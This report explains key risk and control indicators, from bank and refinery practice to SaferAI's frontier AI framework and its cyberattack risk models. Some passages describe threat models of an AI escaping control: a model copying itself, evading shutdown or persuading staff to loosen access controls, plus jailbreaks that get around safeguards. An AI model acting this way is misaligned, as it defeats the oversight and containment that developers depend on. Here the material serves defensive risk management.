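# Key Risk Indicators and Key Control Indicators in Frontier AI Risk Management

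## Risk indicators in finance and process safety, and their route to AI

A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurement that an organisation tracks as a proxy for a risk that nobody can measure directly. A key control indicator (KCI) is a proxy for how well a safeguard works. Banks have used both for about two decades. Refineries and chemical plants track similar measures, which they call leading and lagging indicators. Several researchers now propose something similar for the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

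Risk managers need a stand-in because they cannot measure the probability of future harm directly. A bank cannot look up the chance that it will lose ten million pounds to fraud next year, but it can count how many people left the payments department last quarter. If there is good reason to think that this number rises and falls with the chance of fraud, the bank can watch the number instead. It then needs a threshold, a value at which somebody has to act.

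### Operational risk in banks

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Examples include a mistyped order, a fraud and a computer failure. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where bank supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, introduced principles for managing operational risk in 2003. It revised them in 2011, after the financial crisis, and again in 2021 in *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021). The current text, the Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), lists metrics as one of seven tools for finding and assessing these risks, along with records of losses and near misses, tests of controls, and workshops on extreme scenarios. Banks track the metrics over time against agreed thresholds or limits. They also distinguish inherent risk, which is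 the exposure before any controls, from residual risk, which is what remains after them. Residual risk can grow because the exposure has grown or because a control has decayed, so a bank needs indicators of both.

The Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body for risk managers, defines KRIs and KCIs in its guidance *Key Risk Indicators* (2010). A KRI gives information on the level of exposure to a particular risk. Customer complaints are an example, because when they rise, it is more likely that staff are making a systematic mistake. A KCI gives information on whether a particular control meets its purpose. For example, a bank might count the network access rights that nobody has reviewed within the required period. This count shows whether the bank is still carrying out one of its defences against network misuse, not how many people are attempting it.

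The same metric can be a KRI or a KCI, depending on who uses it and for what. The Institute of Operational Risk gives the example of trades that a bank's dealers have made but the other party has not yet confirmed. For the team that obtains confirmations, the backlog is a KCI because it shows how far their control has fallen behind. For the team that later settles the trades, it is a KRI because unconfirmed trades are more likely to fail at settlement. For the dealers, it is at most a performance indicator, a count of their own errors. A list of metrics therefore cannot show which are KRIs and which are KCIs unless it also gives their users and purposes.

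Thresholds usually come in steps. In one of the Institute's examples, staff turnover above 20% is reported to the operational risk committee, and turnover above 25% is reported to the board.

Beasley, Branson and Hancock (2010) define the KRI more narrowly in *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management*, written for COSO, a joint body of American accounting and auditing associations. They reserve the term for early signals, whereas key performance indicators mostly record results. For a company worried about unpaid bills, last quarter's write-offs are a performance indicator, since those customers have already failed to pay. The published accounts of the company's 25 largest customers can serve as a KRI, because financial trouble appears there before a customer misses a payment.

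To find such signals, Beasley and colleagues work backwards from the bad event. If a company fears breaching a covenant, a condition in its loan agreement, falling sales and dwindling cash tend to come shortly before the breach. Rising input prices, labour disputes, the loss of key staff or a slump in a customer's industry come earlier. Indicators nearer the root cause give managers more time to respond, but they are less closely tied to a breach, since key staff can leave for many reasons that never lead to one. Beasley and colleagues want management to set the trigger values in advance, along with the action for each.

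Leading indicators are meant to give early warning, but the Institute of Operational Risk regards truly leading ones as rare. It points out that extrapolating a past trend does not produce one. Collecting and checking data takes time, so even the latest figure describes the past. The Institute also warns of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. For example, managers under pressure to reduce the number of complaints may make it harder to complain.

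This literature offers little evidence that KRIs reduce losses. Beasley and colleagues support their case with illustrations, such as a grocery chain and a buffet restaurant that watches petrol prices, rather than with loss data. They also caution that a badly designed KRI can create false security, and that firms usually have no internal data on risks they have never encountered. Wide endorsement of KRIs does not show that they are widely used. In its 2014 review, the Basel Committee found that banks had made "insufficient progress" on the principles as a whole, eleven years after their introduction. The banks graded themselves by questionnaire, and their answers were not checked on site.

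### Leading and lagging indicators in process safety

Process safety is the prevention of large releases, fires and explosions in plants that handle dangerous substances. It differs from personal safety, which concerns falls, cuts and similar injuries. The difference became widely known after an accident at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. Operators overfilled a distillation tower, flammable liquid escaped and ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. Managers had taken the site's improving personal injury rate as a sign of safety in general. But injury rates mostly reflect frequent, minor accidents. They are barely affected by a faulty level gauge or a backlog of repairs, so they could improve while the risk of a disaster grew.

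Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had been working with the chemical industry on the same problem since an investigation into incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex. This work led to HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), known by its series number HSG254. Its main idea is "dual assurance", which means that every critical control gets at least one leading and one lagging indicator. A leading indicator comes from routine checks that people are carrying out the key activities behind a control as intended. A lagging indicator counts the times the control failed to deliver its result, including near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. HSG254 draws on the psychologist James Reason's model of accidents, in which a disaster happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. The two indicators are used to find holes in each layer before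 that happens.

A company first lists what can go wrong and which controls guard against it. For each control, it writes down what success would look like and derives the lagging indicator from that. It only then identifies which parts of the control must work for it to succeed, and attaches leading indicators to those parts. Management, not the person who runs the activity, sets a "tolerance" for each leading indicator. This serves as a threshold beyond which senior managers must investigate.

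HSE gives the example of a chemical storage site with two tank farms of 80 tanks each. One control is inspection and maintenance, which succeeds if no hose, valve, pipe or tank fails and unexpectedly releases its contents. The lagging indicator is the number of such releases. The two leading indicators are the share of safety-critical equipment that performs to specification when inspected or tested, and the share of repairs that staff finish on time. HSE rejects the share of inspections done on schedule, a popular measure, because the condition of the equipment is more closely tied to the desired result. It also rejects the number of fires from faulty electrical equipment, because such fires should be so rare that the count would provide little information. A useful lagging indicator therefore counts small failures that are common enough to show a pattern, rather than disasters.

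Pairing leading and lagging indicators also lets a company check them against each other. If the leading indicators look bad while the lagging one looks fine, the company is probably measuring something too remote from the control that matters. HSE gives the example of counting completed induction courses when safety depends on competence in one particular process. If the leading indicators look fine but releases keep happening, the control itself probably does not work, even when people carry it out faithfully.

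After Texas City the American Petroleum Institute drew up a common scheme for refineries and petrochemical plants, Recommended Practice 754, first published in 2010. It arranges indicators in four tiers:

- Tier 1 counts the more serious releases of material from the equipment meant to contain it.
- Tier 2 counts releases with lesser consequences.
- Tier 3 counts challenges to the safety systems, such as a process that strays outside its safe operating limits.
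- Tier 4 covers operating discipline and the management system, for example overdue inspections.

Companies can compare themselves with one another on Tiers 1 and 2, which have uniform definitions. Tiers 3 and 4 are mainly for use within a site. From Tier 1 to Tier 4, events become more frequent and less harmful, and the indicators shift gradually from lagging to leading.

The gradual shift points to a difficulty with the terms "leading" and "lagging" themselves. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist known for studies of industrial disasters, argued in *Safety Science* in 2009 that they have no settled meaning. He compared HSG254 with the report of the independent panel on BP's American refineries and found that neither used the terms consistently. He thought the distinction mattered little and that the important thing was to measure whether the controls worked.

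Sources on finance and process safety distinguish leading from lagging indicators in different ways. HSE classifies them by how a fault is discovered. A faulty valve feeds a leading indicator if a routine test finds the fault, and a lagging one if a spill reveals it. Beasley and colleagues classify indicators by their position in a chain of causes. The Institute of Operational Risk gives the example of unresolved customer complaints, which are lagging because the trouble has already occurred, current because somebody still has to deal with it, and possibly leading because a lawsuit may follow.

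Urban Kjellén, a Norwegian safety researcher, replied in the same journal with a stricter definition, that a leading indicator changes before the level of risk does. This is hard to apply because nobody can observe the level of risk, which is why indicators are needed. It is easier to define "leading" and "lagging" relative to a specific harm. An indicator is leading for a harm if the measurement comes before that harm and leaves time to act, and lagging if it counts harms or failures that have already happened. A small leak is then both a lagging indicator of failed containment and a leading indicator of an explosion.

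### What a 2023 review carried over to AI

AI companies already have measurements that could serve as KRIs. One is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, usually in a dangerous field such as hacking or biology. Before the releases of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, the Alignment Research Center tested whether the models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. Companies have since tied such tests to safety frameworks, which are published policies for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023.

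Shortly before that, Koessler and Schuett (2023), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviewed risk assessment techniques from older industries in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. They started from IEC 31010, an international standard that catalogues such techniques, and added others from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, for a total of more than 100. They then removed techniques that covered only business risks, neglected rare and extreme events, or served to keep people reliable at routine tasks, as well as many that engineers had developed for hardware failures. The last two exclusions were provisional. Koessler and Schuett want the relevant techniques reconsidered if AI companies come to have routine tasks in which a slip could cause a catastrophe, such as monitoring a dangerous system.

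Ten techniques remained, in three groups that follow the usual steps of a risk assessment.

| Step | Technique | What a company does |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Scenario analysis | Develops possible futures and looks for the risks in each |
| Identification | Fishbone method | Reasons backwards from a bad event to its causes |
| Identification | Typologies and taxonomies | Sorts known risks into categories and looks for gaps |
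| Analysis | Causal mapping | Draws how events influence one another |
| Analysis | Delphi technique | Collects expert forecasts over several anonymous rounds |
| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Asks experts how one event changes the odds of others |
| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Maps causes, consequences and controls around one event |
| Analysis | System-theoretic process analysis | Looks for ways in which a whole control structure can fail |
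| Evaluation | Checklists | Puts standard questions before a recurring decision |
| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Ranks risks by likelihood and consequence |

Bow tie analysis comes closest to the practice of process plants. The analyst writes an undesired event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the event, and reactive controls go between the event and the consequences. The finished diagram looks like a bow tie.

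Koessler and Schuett apply it to a model that copies itself during or right after training. On the left, the model might have access to the training software or to spare hardware, or might persuade people to grant such access. Preventive controls include air gapping (keeping the computers off any outside network) and requiring several people to authorise access together. On the right, the model or its copies might evade the shutdown mechanism, staff might not know whether they had found every copy, or nobody might notice the copying. Reactive controls include limits on physical access, automated detection of copies, and an incident response plan.

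Access controls appear on both sides of this diagram. A model that could persuade staff not to apply them would weaken both prevention and response, but a bow tie does not show this because it treats each path as separate. Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that the method assumes linear chains and ignores interactions between causes, consequences and controls. They still recommend it because it is simple and directs attention to controls.

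Koessler and Schuett also do not assign indicators to the controls in their example, which would be the next step under HSG254. For the detection of copies, a leading indicator might be the share of deliberately planted copies that the detector finds in drills, and a lagging indicator might be the number of unauthorised copies discovered by other means. KRIs and KCIs are not among the ten techniques the review selects or the roughly three dozen it lists as excluded, so the review is not evidence for or against using them in AI. It probably omits them because it covers risk assessment, whereas indicators are mostly used to monitor risks afterwards.

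There are still links to indicators. One is the attention to controls, which extends to risk matrices. Where likelihood is too uncertain to estimate, Koessler and Schuett suggest rating vulnerability instead, mainly by whether controls exist and work, which is what a KCI measures. Another link is scenario analysis. If events keep unfolding as a dangerous scenario described, a company can treat this as a warning sign, much as the restaurant chain treats the price of petrol.

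The Delphi technique can produce forecasts when there is no record of past losses. Experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous reasoning and revise their answers, usually over two to four rounds. Before training a model, a company could ask experts how likely particular dangerous capabilities are to emerge. Koessler and Schuett know of only one study of the method's long-term accuracy, in which participants correctly judged whether 14 of 18 scenarios about the American mental health profession would come true within 30 years. That result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how well the method forecasts unprecedented events.

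Of the excluded techniques, hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), best known from food production, is the most similar to a KRI with a threshold. A company using HACCP finds the points in a process where it can monitor and control a hazard, sets a critical limit at each, and decides in advance what corrective action to take if a measurement passes the limit. In a dairy, the limit might be a minimum temperature for heating milk. Koessler and Schuett left HACCP out because it may be too simple for catastrophic AI risks, which involve complex interactions between many events, and because it goes beyond assessing risks to treating them. The first reason also applies to bow tie analysis, which they kept, and the second is about scope. Neither shows that limits with prearranged responses would fail at an AI company.

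A critical limit for milk is based on long experience of which temperatures kill which bacteria, and on a shared view of how much illness is acceptable. AI companies have no equivalent of either. Koessler and Schuett leave open how a company should set its risk tolerance, the level of risk that it is not to exceed. They see the problem as circular, because a company needs the results of risk assessments to choose a sensible tolerance and needs a tolerance to judge those results. Until it chooses one, it has no principled reason to act at one value of an indicator rather than another, however much it measures. In 2025, Siméon Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published a framework that makes this choice an explicit step.

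## How SaferAI's framework pairs risk thresholds with control thresholds

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) derives every other threshold from the risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company decides to accept. The company then works out which KRI values would mean the risk exceeds that level, and how well its safeguards would have to work, as measured by KCIs, to bring the risk back down. It applies the safeguards, keeps measuring both kinds of indicator, and pauses development if the safeguards cannot reach the required KCI value.

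Campos and colleagues chose this order because they saw no well-defined risk tolerance in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Without one, risk can keep growing as models become more capable.

### Setting the tolerance

Campos and colleagues would prefer companies to state their risk tolerance in numbers, as a probability and a severity per unit of time. For example, a company might accept a less than 1% chance per year of causing $500 million in economic damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, the company can describe a harmful scenario in words and put a number only on its probability. It might accept at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and colleagues regard this use of scenarios as a short-term solution.

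The numerical version is ambiguous because Campos and colleagues describe it as the product of probability and severity, but their examples cap the probability of one particular loss. A 1% chance of losing $500 million and a 10% chance of losing $50 million have the same product, $5 million. A cap on the probability of a $500 million loss doesn't limit the probability of a $50 million loss, so a company would need several caps, or a limit on the product itself, to cover both.

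In principle, Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, because the tolerance represents the risk that society as a whole accepts. AI had no such regulator when they wrote in early 2025, so they asked companies to set and document their own tolerance, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

SaferAI's essay *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that any company with a capability threshold has already implicitly chosen a risk tolerance, even if it thinks such numbers are too uncertain to publish. The essay describes a typical argument about whether a company's safeguards are sufficient. One person thinks they are too weak because a certain attack could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that attack at about 5% and finds this acceptable, since inaction seems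 at least as risky. Their disagreement is then about how much risk is acceptable, which no test of the model can settle. Koessler and colleagues argue in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that explicit limits on risk are more principled than limits on capability, but harder to use.

Campos and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as their example of a regulator setting the limit. The FAA allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The FAA circular they rely on, *System Design and Analysis* (1988), defines a catastrophic failure as one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

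The current FAA guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), applies this limit to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to all catastrophic accidents together, as Campos and colleagues suggest. The number goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to failures of the aircraft's systems. They concluded that all such failures together should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking this total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours. The FAA does not treat the figure as a target for the accident rate. It also requires manufacturers to show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

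Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a risk budget, like the one the British regulators divided up. A company may "spend" risk up to the total, dividing it among the capabilities it wants to develop. If it concentrates on coding, it might allot a larger share to cyberattacks and leave less for other risks. Campos and colleagues want experts to guide the division, considering each capability's expected benefits and the company's priorities. However, the British regulators could start from a record of past accidents, which AI companies lack.

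Campos and colleagues divide the budget within a company, but not between companies. If ten companies each accepted an independent 1% annual chance of the same kind of disaster, society would face an almost 10% annual chance of at least one. This is another reason to have a regulator set the total.

### Deriving the paired thresholds

The company next translates its tolerance into thresholds on things it can measure. The most important KRI will usually measure the model's capabilities, for example by its score on hacking tasks. Campos and colleagues also call for external KRIs, which track changes outside the company. Criminals may use language models more often, or somebody may build better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Either change can make an existing model more dangerous, and a company that looked only at its old test results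 would miss it.

If a KRI reaches its threshold, a KCI must reach a corresponding threshold. The company connects the two thresholds through a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a hazard leads to harm, with a probability or quantity for each step. Experts supply many of these estimates.

The tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold depend on one another, so that any two of them fix the third. An invented case shows how. Suppose that a model without safeguards would cause a certain harm with probability *p* in a year, and that safeguards remove a share *c* of this risk. The residual risk is *p*(1 − *c*), which must not exceed the tolerance *T*:

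*p*(1 − *c*) ≤ *T*, and therefore *c* ≥ 1 − *T*/*p*

With a tolerance of 1% a year, the safeguards have to meet these requirements:

| Annual risk without safeguards (*p*) | Share the safeguards must remove (*c*) | Share that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 80% | 20% |
| 8% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 98% | 2% |

Here *p* stands in for the KRI and *c* for the KCI. A real company would also need to know which test score corresponds to a *p* of 8% and which jailbreak rate corresponds to a *c* of 87.5%.

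The company can also read the table from right to left. If the best available safeguards remove 80% of the risk, *p* may not exceed 5%, so the company has to keep its model below the capability level at which *p* would pass 5%. Campos and colleagues think companies are usually in this position. Few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so companies mostly have to take *c* as given, and capability is the main thing they can vary.

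The required share rises ever more slowly as *p* grows, which makes the task look easier than it is. If a company's safeguards need to reach 95% and only reach 90%, it misses its KCI threshold by five percentage points, but its residual risk is twice the tolerance. The formula also treats *c* as independent of *p*. In practice, a more capable model may be better at getting around its safeguards, which would lower *c* as the required share rises.

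Both problems are reasons to build safety margins into the thresholds. SaferAI's later paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls for such margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. In the invented case, a company with safeguards of 80% might stop at an estimated *p* of 3% instead of 5%.

### Containment, deployment and assurance

According to Campos and colleagues, a KCI threshold shows whether safeguards are working well enough and expresses the combined effect of several safeguards in one number. This lets a company decide how much protection it needs before choosing how to provide it. Campos and colleagues ask for KCIs for three kinds of safeguard.

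**Containment** measures control who can access the model, mostly through information security. Some also aim to confine a model that acts on its own. If a company has no continuous metric for containment, it can use security levels, which describe the kinds of attackers that would probably fail to steal the model. Campos and colleagues accept such a level only if outsiders have audited it.

**Deployment** measures limit misuse and accidents once people are using the model. Examples are input and output filters and customer identity checks. A KCI could be the model's score on a benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. It could also be the number of jailbroken interactions per month through the API, the interface that connects customers' software to the model. This count can mislead because it rises with the number of customers and includes only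 the jailbreaks that the company detects, so a worse detector produces a lower count.

SaferAI's post announcing the framework lists the percentage of jailbroken API interactions as a possible KRI, but the paper treats jailbroken interactions as a KCI. Either classification can be right, as with the unconfirmed trades at a bank, but a company writing an if-then rule has to choose one. If it used the percentage as both, the same evidence of a failing filter would trigger the requirement for a safeguard and measure how well that safeguard works.

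**Assurance processes** are meant to provide positive evidence that a model with dangerous capabilities is safe. The company needs this evidence once a model can do serious harm, because poor results on capability evaluations can no longer serve as sufficient evidence of safety. The paper's example of a KCI, from interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), is the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse engineer to a given standard of accuracy.

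Campos and colleagues acknowledge that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gives strong guarantees for large language models. They ask companies for credible plans to develop one, but a plan does not meet a KCI threshold. If a model became capable enough to require strong assurance before such a process existed, the company would have to pause development under the framework's rule.

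### Testing the Cybench example

Campos and colleagues illustrate a complete rule with an example that they describe as fictional. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the company must maintain security level 3 in order to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. (The paper actually refers to damages "below $500M", presumably a slip.)

The security levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. They run from level 1, which is likely to stop amateurs, to level 5, which protects against top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. A company at level 3 can probably stop cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees. All five levels concern theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities. RAND acknowledges that misuse of legitimate APIs also matters,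 but the report does not cover it.

Security level 3 therefore cannot keep the risk below 1% on its own, unless misuse through normal access contributes very little. A criminal planning an attack can try to steal the model, but can also open an account and try to jailbreak it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the annual risk of 8% consists of 3% from stolen copies and 5% from misuse of normal access. Perfect protection against theft would still leave 5%. If level 3 removed nine-tenths of the theft risk, 0.3% would remain, and deployment safeguards would have to reduce the other 5% to 0.7%, a cut of 86%. Some level 3 measures, such as blocking potentially malicious queries, might also hinder ordinary misuse, but RAND chose them to protect the weights.

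The rule therefore needs a deployment KCI as well as the containment KCI. The framework calls for both, so the flaw is in the example.

SaferAI concedes in its post that the "if" half of the rule is also incomplete. The risk depends on how the company deploys the model and how many copies can run, as well as on what the model can do. A score of 60% means less risk if a few hundred vetted researchers have access than if anyone can sign up. SaferAI thinks thresholds should combine capabilities with deployment conditions, but it left this for later versions to keep the framework simple and close to what companies already do.

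### From planning to release

Under the hold rule, a company that cannot achieve the required KCI threshold must pause development until it has sufficient controls. Campos and colleagues try to make such pauses rare by having the company do most of the work before the final training run, when it identifies known risks, builds its risk models, sets its risk tolerance and derives the thresholds. It can also predict which KRI thresholds the new model will cross by using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the computing power used to train it.

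Starting early helps because strong security takes a long time to build, and a company that waited for test results would have a dangerous model before it had protection. The staff who set the thresholds are also under less commercial pressure when the release is still far off.

The company measures its KRIs and KCIs continuously during training, because an AI model could cause harm before training ends, for example by escaping its developers' control. Campos and colleagues want the company to repeat capability evaluations after a set increase in computing power and also after a set period of time, since better prompts and tools can improve a model after training. The evaluations should estimate the upper limit of what the model can do, and testers should try as hard as an attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities. Independent experts should check the methods and run their own evaluations.

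The company also needs open-ended red teaming, in which experts probe the AI model for dangers that nobody listed in advance. For example, a risk model for biological weapons might consider only what the AI model learned in training, but if the AI model can process very long inputs, a user could supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. After such a discovery, the company has to revise the risk model, and perhaps the thresholds.

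After release, API logs can show actual incidents, which are closer to real harm than any benchmark score. A company can set KRI thresholds on these incidents in case its earlier risk model was too optimistic. For instance, if language models caused more than a set number of serious cyberattacks, the company would add safeguards.

The hold rule is less useful at this stage because it applies to development. Suppose criminal use of a released model crosses a KRI threshold and the company has no adequate safeguard. Pausing work on the next model would leave the released one available. The company would have to restrict or withdraw it to bring risk back within its tolerance, and the rule does not mention either step.

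Throughout all of this, the company keeps a risk register, a central record that staff update as often as necessary. SaferAI distinguishes it from the risk management policy, which should stay fairly stable. For each risk, the register contains:

- the risk owner, the person responsible for managing it
- the risk level of the company's riskiest model, before and after safeguards
- the KRIs
- the KCIs and the state of the safeguards
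- the pairs of KRI and KCI values, with the residual risk expected for each
- an action plan with deadlines, responsibilities and resources.

The list of pairs makes the register more useful than an ordinary list of metrics, because a reader can check a current test score against the safeguards it requires. But recording only the riskiest model means that a company with several dangerous models in use could keep each one within the tolerance and still exceed it in total.

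A senior manager owns each risk and may want to release the model on time. Campos and colleagues therefore add a chief risk officer, who advises and challenges the risk owners but owns no risks, along with board oversight and independent audits.

### Limits that the authors concede

Campos and colleagues admit that companies cannot yet carry out the central step rigorously. To set either kind of threshold, companies need to know how AI would cause harm in the real world, and researchers do not yet understand this in enough detail. Existing quantitative methods also cannot show that a given KCI threshold keeps the risk below the tolerance. Both *p* and *c* are currently rough estimates.

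SaferAI argues for using rough estimates anyway, citing the history of nuclear power. According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, the industry's first probability estimates were poor, but producing them led experts to publish their methods and accept outside criticism, and the estimates improved. SaferAI has since built nine probabilistic models of AI-enabled cyberattacks, which Papadatos presents as a first attempt to do the same for AI.

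## How an indicator is tied to an estimate of harm

A score of 60% on Cybench, the benchmark in SaferAI's fictional threshold, describes what an AI model can do in a test. It does not show how many criminals will use the model, whom they will attack, how well the victims will defend themselves or what a successful attack will cost. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) therefore treats capability scores as proxies for a hazard, the source of a possible harm, not as measures of risk. To estimate harm from a score, a company needs a risk model that includes the missing factors and specifies how each changes with the score.

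*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), which SaferAI published in December, describes six steps for building such risk models. Modelers choose a scenario, split it into factors, estimate the risk without AI, choose KRIs, have experts estimate each factor at several KRI levels, and combine the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

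### The baseline without AI

A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a way of attacking. SaferAI's starting taxonomies allow 560 combinations in cybersecurity. Murray and colleagues favoured those that are realistic, common in the past and likely to worsen with AI. The final nine scenarios range from amateurs redirecting invoice payments to states stealing missile designs.

One scenario is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. A gang of about ten experienced criminals enters through a flaw in a public web application, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The risk model has four factors:

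*annual damage = number of gangs × attacks per gang per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack*

The gang has to complete a series of steps, so its chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each one. Murray and colleagues take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics, and estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded.

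| Step | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Enter through the web application | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Map the network | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Gather valuable data | 90% |
| Control the malware from outside | 90% |
| Copy the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the data and disable backups | 80% |
| **All steps** | **6.4%** |

Murray and colleagues assume 10 gangs that each attack 200 companies a year. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since roughly 30% of victims pay and the mean payment is about $550,000. With 6.4% of attacks succeeding and the damage from each rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8M, or about $102 million a year.

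Many of these inputs are uncertain because criminals don't disclose failed attacks and victims often keep quiet. Two of the sources put the share of victims who pay at about 30%, while a third puts it at 56%. To check whether the inputs were plausible, Murray and colleagues calculated that each gang member would bring in about $210,000 a year before costs. If everyone in the ransomware trade earned at that rate, total ransoms would be about $600 million, which is reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted for 2024.

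SaferAI also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. Before sending a risk model to a cybersecurity expert, the team falsified 3 of its 12 probabilities and the reasons given for them. The expert disputed all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and reviewers who see a finished risk model may still anchor on its smaller errors.

### From a benchmark to a change in risk

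Several kinds of evidence could serve as KRIs, including benchmarks, incident reports, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks, because incident reports are scarce and uplift studies are expensive and soon out of date. They use a benchmark only if researchers accept it as meaningful, its tasks resemble the steps of the scenario and can be ranked by difficulty, and the best AI models still score well below the maximum.

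The nine risk models use two cybersecurity benchmarks as KRIs, Cybench and BountyBench, chosen from the 24 considered. Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" exercises, which are security puzzles where the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. The exercises are ranked by difficulty, based on how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

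The KRI level used in the risk model is the hardest task an AI model can solve more than nine times out of ten. For a given task, experts assume that attackers have full access to an AI model that can solve that task and all easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate one factor, such as the chance of gaining administrator rights.

In the ransomware scenario, ten factors need such estimates. Murray and colleagues leave out steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, since AI can add little there. Each factor has five tasks from the relevant benchmark, so each expert gives 50 estimates. An estimate consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate everything again, in a variant of the Delphi technique that doesn't aim for consensus.

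Modest increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises the number of gangs from 10 to 12, the attacks per gang from 200 to 240 and the chance of success from 6.4% to 8%. No factor grows by more than a quarter, but annual damage rises from $102 million to $184 million, an uplift of 1.8. Similarly, if AI made each of the nine steps in an attack 5% more likely to succeed, in relative terms, the whole attack would become about 55% more likely to succeed.

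So far the calculation contains only KRIs. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards, because even frontier models remain open to jailbreaks. They note that a further factor, the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access, could represent the safeguards. A KCI would provide evidence for this factor. In the invented example, if safeguards kept nine out of ten gangs from using the AI model, they would remove nine-tenths of the added $82 million and leave a total of about $110 million. Safeguards could not bring the total below $102 million, because gangs would still cause that much damage without AI. A company that sets a risk tolerance for cyberattacks therefore has to specify whether the tolerance applies to all the damage or only to the part that AI adds.

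### Combining the estimates

Multiplying best guesses hides how uncertain they are, so Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation. They fit a probability distribution to each expert's range for each factor. The simulation then picks an expert at random, draws one value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to get a figure for annual damage. After 100,000 repetitions, the figures form a distribution showing which totals are likely, given the experts' estimates. Taking all the values in a run from one expert avoids mixing answers that rest on incompatible assumptions.

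The resulting distribution describes uncertainty about the average damage per year, not how much damage varies from year to year, so a company whose tolerance caps the annual probability of a particular loss can't check that limit against it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may want the probability of exceeding a given loss, and that rare, extreme losses need separate modelling.

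### A pilot with one indicator and one factor

SaferAI had tried out the central step, linking a benchmark to a probability, in March 2025. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025) used a scenario in which a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company. The study covered only the chance that the group, once inside, develops and deploys malware. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% without AI.

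The experts met online for two hours and considered five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5½ hours. For each task, they had 7½ minutes to read it and make a first estimate, 5 minutes to discuss it and 2½ minutes to revise their estimate. Of the 20 people invited, seven completed estimates for all five tasks, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of those seven people because they had misunderstood the question.

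On average, the experts thought the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest tasks, the range was 40% to 65%.

The experts behind these averages worked in two groups, which reached different estimates. For the hardest task, the final estimates were 70%, 70% and 75% in one group and 38% and 38% in the other. The mean of 58% is not close to any expert's estimate. If the other factors stayed the same, the lowest estimate would imply about 1.5 times the baseline damage and the highest three times.

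The first group reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so an AI model that solves such hard problems would help them a great deal. The second group thought the exercises were too tidy, because real malware development involves many connected problems, and that using an AI model well is itself a rare skill. Discussion brought people closer within a group. On the fourth task, one member of the first group moved from 40% to 55%, towards the 60% given by the others in the group. But the groups never heard each other's arguments, so the result may have depended partly on how people were grouped.

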